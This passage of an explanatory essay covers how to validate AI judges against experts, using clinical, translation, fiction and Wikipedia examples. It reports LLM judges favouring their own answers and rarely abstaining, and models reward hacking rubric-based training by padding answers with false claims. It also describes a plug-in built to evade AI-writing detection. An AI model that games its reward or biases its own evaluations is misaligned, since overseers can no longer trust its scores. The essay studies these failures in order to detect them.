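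*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* compared four language models with professional linguists. GPT-5.2 reached an average F1 of 0.55 against the linguists, while the other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. GPT-5.2's score ranged from 0.34 to 0.78 depending on the language, so a team that had checked it only in its best language would have been far too confident about the others. The models were not the strongest available, and two of the four ran with extended reasoning switched off. The study had only one linguist per language, so it could not measure how well two professionals would have agreed.

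A model can also help check the human annotators. For translations from English into Hindi and Thai, Gemini's marks agreed much better with one round of human marks than with the other, and the two human rounds barely agreed with each other. This doesn't prove which round was wrong, but it gives the team a reason to recheck the round that agreed less with Gemini.

### Judges that favour their own answers and rarely abstain

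A model judge may agree well with experts on average and still be unfair to particular systems. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five language models fill in the missing word or phrase in 3,800 German medical exam questions. Ten physicians and nine language models then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. On the 200 questions that all ten physicians marked, the best model judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 when each was compared with the other nine.

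Five of the judges had also answered the questions. Four of them accepted their own answers more often than judges from other model families accepted the same answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points. Judges also tended to mark models from their own family more leniently. The exact size of this bias is uncertain, because the calculation doesn't subtract a judge's general leniency, and a judge that marks every model leniently would show the same pattern. But even half of it could matter, because the two best models were only about nine points apart by the physicians' marks.

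Other studies disagree about how common it is for models to favour their own answers. Buckley and colleagues found no systematic preference in GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.6. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), the newer GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its rankings correlated slightly negatively with the specialists', with an average tau of −0.20. The average was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. The judges usually agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but not about the order of the rest, and they reported larger gaps between systems. The simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different model family than any of the systems it marks.

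In the German study, the typical physician also abstained from judging answers more often than most of the models did. Both groups had instructions to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine models abstained on about 0.5% or less overall, and the two that agreed best with the physicians never did. When such a judge is wrong, its output gives the hospital no sign that it should ask a physician.

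Philipp and colleagues caution that more abstentions would help only if the judge abstained on answers it was likely to get wrong. A team could instead run two judges from different families and send their disagreements to an expert, but that won't catch mistakes the judges share. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four LLM judges marked whether 50 AI answers had dealt properly with missing information. All four were more lenient than the stricter of two independent clinicians, by 14 to 32 percentage points. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, so how lenient the judges seem depends partly on which expert the team compares them with.

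### Which criteria models can apply

Models do best when they only have to find something in the text or compare it with a document they have. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), GPT-5.1 extracted diagnoses and next steps from AI answers and decided whether a clinician's argument had changed the AI's conclusion. When a clinician checked the results, at least 95% of what GPT-5.1 had reported was right, and it had found at least 96% of what it should have. Checking the warfarin rule is a similar task, since the summary either gives the reason for the new dose or doesn't.

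A model judge can agree closely with experts on one label and still fail on a related one. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), a panel of three models read simulated emergency consultations and decided whether the AI doctor had given in to the patient's demands. The panel's kappa with each of two clinicians was about 0.94 or higher. One clinician also labelled 5% of the 95 conversations "avoidance" and the other 11%, but the panel's majority verdict was never "avoidance".

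Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, tuned a model judge's instructions separately for each of several criteria, using six physicians' scores from 0 to 3. On new cases, the judge's average error fell from 1.22 points to 0.63 on whether an opinion kept to the facts of the case, and from 0.89 to 0.50 on the treatment plan. It rose slightly on safety, from 1.00 to 1.07. It stayed at 1.67 on the quality of the final conclusion, which combined clarity, accuracy, evidence and uncertainty. Always answering 1.5 would have given a smaller error. Splitting that criterion into its parts would at least show which of them the judge scores poorly.

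A hospital could reasonably have a model check for missing reasons and wrong drug names, once the model has passed a test on the hospital's own notes. Clinicians should still judge safety and whether a note has captured what mattered in the conversation. Padding is somewhere in between. A model could probably learn to find repeated explanations, but even editors disagree about whether a particular reader needs the repetition. General language models have also been weak judges of writing quality, though the evidence comes mostly from older ones. Where experts disagree, a team can train a model to follow one expert's standard, but it should name the expert and not call the result correct.

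### When experts need to check again

None of these studies establishes how long a judge stays accurate. Philipp and colleagues recommend checking periodically, and note that companies may update the models behind the judges. Retesting after specific changes is more useful than retesting on a fixed schedule. The team should repeat the full test, with new expert marks, whenever it changes the judge's model or instructions, revises a criterion, or starts marking a different AI system or a new kind of case.

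Between those tests, an expert can reread a small random sample each month, including outputs the judge passed, because rereading only the flagged ones would never reveal a missed fault. In the earlier figures, the judge flags 300 of 1,000 outputs and misses 57 faults, so about 8% of the 700 it passes are faulty. An expert who rereads 60 of the passed outputs should therefore find about five faulty ones. Finding twelve would be a good reason to stop relying on the judge until the team has tested it again.

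## Does a better score mean better work?

A hospital can check whether its judge still agrees with its clinicians by rereading a sample of summaries each month. It still won't know from this check whether patients and their family doctors benefit from the summaries that clinicians prefer. The score may also stop reflecting the quality of the summaries once developers train a system to raise it.

### Professionals and other readers

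In 2018, a research team reported that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. Its raters were bilingual crowd workers who judged one sentence at a time. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) had different raters compare the same translations. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked one human and two machine translations of 299 sentences, without knowing which was which. The professionals clearly preferred the human translation to the better of the two machine translations. The three researchers also ranked the human translation first, but by a margin small enough to be due to chance.

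Five people are too few to represent two groups, and the three non-experts were not typical readers, since all were native Chinese speakers who worked on language software. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a much larger test with fiction and literary non-fiction. AI models and graduates of creative writing programs wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 trained writers and 516 college-educated general readers compared pairs of passages blind. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the published odds imply that trained writers judged the AI passage better written about a quarter of the time, compared with about 57% for general readers. Agreement (kappa) was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers, who leaned toward AI as a group but hardly agreed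 about individual passages.

The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors. After this, the trained writers chose the AI passage 58% of the time and the general readers 70%. Before fine-tuning, trained writers tended to dislike passages that an AI detector found easy to recognise. Clichés and similar features explained about 16% of that effect before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, a related analysis from 2026, counted majority votes and found that the gap between the two groups' preferences on quality shrank from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7. It suggests that fine-tuning removed the clichés and awkward phrases by which experts recognised AI prose.

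### What a single sentence hides

Läubli and colleagues also tested whether raters need to see the whole text. Professional translators compared the human translation with the better machine translation and chose the one that conveyed the Chinese more accurately. They saw some of the text as isolated sentences and some as complete news articles.

| What the translators saw | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
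|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

Only the result for whole articles was statistically significant. One article was about a festival in Hong Kong, which appeared in the machine's text as the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Anyone who saw both sentences would notice the problem, but someone who saw only the second might accept the wrong name. Repetition can also go unnoticed when readers see only part of a text, so the writers who edited single LAMP paragraphs could have missed it.

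The machine translations date from 2017, so the percentages don't apply to current systems, but raters who see only fragments will still miss faults that depend on the rest of the document, such as inconsistency and repetition. Short passages are useful too, because they provide more data for the same amount of reading. In the study of translated novels by Ferstler and colleagues, readers' preference for the human version was statistically significant only for the short passages, where they made far more comparisons.

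### Do experts see more, or want more?

Experts may notice harm that users discover only later, if at all, and so dislike work that other people accept. A patient reading a discharge summary can't tell that the reason for a new warfarin dose is missing, and may never connect a later bleed with the omission. The online shop's customers won't notice a problem with the duplicated code until a discount goes wrong. In such cases, users' satisfaction is weak evidence of quality because they lack the knowledge to judge the work.

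Alternatively, experts may be defending standards that users don't need. A creative writing graduate who has read thousands of stories can tire of phrases that other readers find vivid. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tried to explain why studies of AI fiction have conflicting results, and found a group of mostly lay readers who valued readable sentences and a varied vocabulary. These readers seem to have been using a different standard from the experts, rather than applying the same one badly.

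Neither explanation covers all the evidence. Most readers of the translated novels preferred the human version even though they weren't professionals, so noticing the difference doesn't always take training. But the general readers in the fiction study saw only 450 words at a time. A cliché that does little harm in a short passage might become tiresome when repeated over 300 pages. If so, the trained writers were reacting early to something other readers would come to dislike. The study can't test this, but it would help to have general readers spend a month with AI prose and then repeat the comparison.

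A team can run a quicker check by pointing out the fault to users. If a family doctor who was happy with a summary changes their mind on learning that a reason is missing, the clinician who complained had noticed something the doctor needed. If a reader still likes an article after an editor points out its clichés, the editor's complaint is more likely to reflect professional taste. But people may agree with an expert out of politeness, so the team should also point out some harmless features and see whether users object to those too.

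### Evidence from what happens afterwards

Stronger evidence would come from what happens when people use the work.

| Expert's complaint | What to measure later |
|---|---|
| The article buries the news | How many readers can say how the council voted |
| The summary omits the reason for a new dose | Wrong doses, bleeding and clots |
| The code repeats a calculation | The time another programmer needs to change it, and the bugs that follow |
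| The translation is too literal | Misunderstandings, and hours spent on retranslation |

Researchers seem to have published very little evidence that links experts' marks to outcomes like these. Even METR's repair times for AI-written code were reviewers' estimates rather than measured times. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* comes closer to measuring rework. Wiki Education, which runs programs for new Wikipedia contributors, checked articles that an AI detector had flagged. In most of them, nearly every sentence with a citation made a claim that the cited source didn't support. Staff spent far more time cleaning up the articles than the contributors had probably spent creating them. But because the articles were selected with a detector, the findings don't show whether an editor's marks would have predicted the cleanup time.

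A hospital could test a disputed complaint such as padding. Clinicians would mark which AI summaries were padded, and someone would shorten a randomly chosen half of those before the hospital sent them all out. The hospital would then count how many family doctors in each half called to ask about something already in the summary. The choice has to be random because patients with complicated illnesses tend to have both longer summaries and more problems afterwards. It would be wrong to leave half the summaries uncorrected when clinicians already consider the fault dangerous, such as a missing reason for a warfarin dose.

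The choice of outcome determines how large the test must be. If padding doubles the share of summaries that lead to a call, from 6% to 12%, the hospital needs about 350 summaries in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If padding instead doubles a rare harm from 1% to 2%, it needs about 2,300 in each half. Most teams will therefore have to rely on calls, delays and repair time, and assume that these are related to serious harm.

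Outcomes won't settle every dispute. For a novel, the reader's experience is the outcome, and newspaper editors may want good prose even if plainer articles inform people just as well.

### Wikipedia's list of signs

A valid complaint may stop being useful once people act on it. Wikipedia's volunteer editors have seen this happen with their list of signs of AI writing. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, a few editors noticed unnatural writing that appeared to be AI-generated, and some of Wikipedia's editors formed WikiProject AI Cleanup. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* reports that the group has tracked such text since late 2023. Its members collected recurring patterns with examples from articles, drafts and discussions, much as a researcher would build a codebook.

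Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing gives a made-up example of a language model turning "inventor of the first train-coupling device" into "a revolutionary titan of industry". The inflated phrase is the sign, but the fault is that readers no longer learn what the person invented. The page warns editors that such patterns are only possible signs of a problem, and that removing them "could just make detection harder". Deleting every grand phrase from the articles that Wiki Education checked wouldn't make the sources support the text.

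Some people have used the list in the way the page warns against. Tech Brew's *AI can write fast, but sounding human is harder* (2026) describes a plug-in that uses the page as a guide to what an AI system should avoid. beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*, quoting the technology site Ars Technica, adds that the plug-in covers 24 patterns and that more than 1,600 people bookmarked it within days. Removing empty phrases can improve a text, especially if the writer replaces them with facts, but a writer can remove all 24 patterns without adding any facts.

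The signs also change as companies release new models. ChatGPT notoriously overused "delve" in 2023 and early 2024, but the word was much rarer by 2025. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (October 2025) quoted the Wikipedia page's entry on em dashes as current guidance. The page now lists them as a historical sign that lasted until September 2026, because some companies have made their chatbots use fewer. It cites a July 2026 study in which ChatGPT used fewer em dashes than professional writers did. It also suggests that heavy use of commas and periods is a new sign, though someone has marked part of that claim as needing a citation.

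### When the sign goes and the fault stays

Suppose a newspaper trains its AI system never to call someone "a revolutionary titan of industry", and the system writes "a figure of lasting influence in transport" instead. A judge that looks for the banned phrase will report an improvement, but readers still won't learn what the person did. If the newspaper bans the second phrase too, the system will produce another vague one. It's better to reward the system for saying what the person did, although the newspaper then has to check that those details are true.

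The score in this example is a proxy, a measure that stands in for what the newspaper wants. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises the proxy while results on the real goal get worse. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Leo Gao and colleagues in which training against a reward model eventually lowered the score from a second reward model that represented the true goal. This decline is called over-optimisation, and it can follow real early gains, so a team that checks only the first few versions may be wrongly reassured.

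Scores that partly measure surface features are especially easy to raise without improving the work. If a reward model trained on editors' corrections works partly by recognising AI prose, a system can raise its score just by sounding less like AI. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that LLM judges favour longer answers. All the automatic measures that Ferstler and colleagues tried, including LLM judges, favoured the AI translations that readers liked less. AI reviewers had checked those translations during production and sent back passages with major problems, which may have made the translations unusually well suited to automatic judges.

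### Training on a rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) followed this process step by step in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. An LLM judge marked each answer against a rubric for that question, and the model learned from the scores. A panel of three stronger models also marked the answers, but its marks were not used in training.

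When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its scores kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. At regular intervals, the researchers checked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. Weighted by points, the share that all three panel members rejected rose from about 39% early in the medical training to 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The HealthBench score of the model trained with the weaker judge peaked after 200 training steps, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its improvement.

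The judges made three kinds of mistake, each about equally often. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for something the answer merely implied, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A judge making the first mistake would pass a summary that gave only the new warfarin dose when the criterion was "gives the new warfarin dose and the reason for it". The weaker judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

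Using a stronger judge for medical training did not solve the whole problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

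The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight went to whether an answer contained something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting, and less than 9% went to whether it was correct or avoided something undesirable. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of the claims were false. A clinician would call many of these answers padded. In HealthBench, about 76% of the weight also rewards answers for containing something. Listing what a good answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble.

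These results have limits. The panel consisted of language models, so nobody knows whether physicians would also have preferred the original model, though the panel agreed with experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agreed with one another. The researchers ran each training set-up only once. They also didn't test whether changing the balance of the rubric would have prevented the decline, the natural next experiment.

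### Criteria the system has not seen

A team can keep some criteria out of training and use them only for testing. A newspaper might train its system to avoid repetition and put the news first, then test whether articles give specific facts and whether readers can say what changed. If scores improve on the training criteria but fall on the test criteria, the system is probably adapting to the rubric. Different editors should write the two sets, since one editor's blind spots would affect both. The test criteria also lose their value if developers keep choosing whichever version scores best on them, because they are then optimising for those criteria by hand.

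*Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a related method, randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step so that the rubric keeps changing. To measure reward hacking, a stronger judge from another model family marks answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps. One warning sign is a growing share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the stronger judge marks as unmet. But both judges apply the same rubric, so comparing them can't reveal a fault that the rubric doesn't cover.

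Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the trained model answer with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. That likelihood rose while training was working. With the weaker judge, it stopped rising partway through, within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked, although the training judge's scores gave no reason to stop. Developers can use this measure to see when the model has stopped learning from the rubric, but not to judge whether the rubric is any good.

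To test the rubric, experts have to compare new work without using it. Every few months, the newspaper could show editors pairs of complete articles, one from the current system and one from an earlier version, and ask which they would rather publish. The editors shouldn't see the scores or know which version is newer. If the score has risen sharply but the new version wins only 50 of 100 comparisons, the articles probably haven't improved, though the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way. Editors should also be able to reject both articles. The newspaper can ask ordinary readers to make the same choice, and look into any fault the two groups disagree about.

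### Retiring and renewing complaints

A team should stop scoring faults that no longer occur, because an old criterion gives every system the same points and can penalise good work. A judge that still deducted points for em dashes would now mark down some professional writers more than ChatGPT. If a fault is absent from 300 randomly chosen outputs, the team can be 95% confident that it affects no more than about 1% of all outputs. That is low enough to retire a complaint about stale phrases, but not one about missing warnings, since a hospital that sends 50,000 summaries a year could still send 500 without the warning.

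Before retiring a complaint, the team should check whether the fault itself has gone or only the sign that usually revealed it. It can ask experts to mark new outputs without seeing the old list, then check whether they raise the same objection in other words. Wikipedia's editors keep historical signs of AI writing on their page because people still use older models and old text still needs checking. A team could likewise keep its retired criteria and test them occasionally in case a new model brings a fault back.

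The experts who mark answers can also supply new complaints. Abdoli and colleagues tested models' knowledge of Egyptian and Iraqi language and culture on 103 questions. Before any model was run, a native speaker wrote down what a correct answer to each question must contain, and these criteria stayed the same for every model. After reading a model's answer, the expert added penalties for its errors and assigned each error one of six failure types, such as an invented proverb. This catches faults that the criteria didn't anticipate. But only one expert marked each answer, so a model's score may fall because its expert was stricter or more thorough.

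*MetaRubric* (2026) automates part of this by revising criteria during training in response to the system's own errors, while keeping the original requirements. That can close loopholes quickly, but practitioners' complaints are still needed to catch faults the automatic judge can't detect. With either method, each generation of models takes a somewhat different test, so total scores aren't comparable across generations. The team can report scores on the unchanged criteria separately to show progress over time, and use the new complaints to decide what to fix next.
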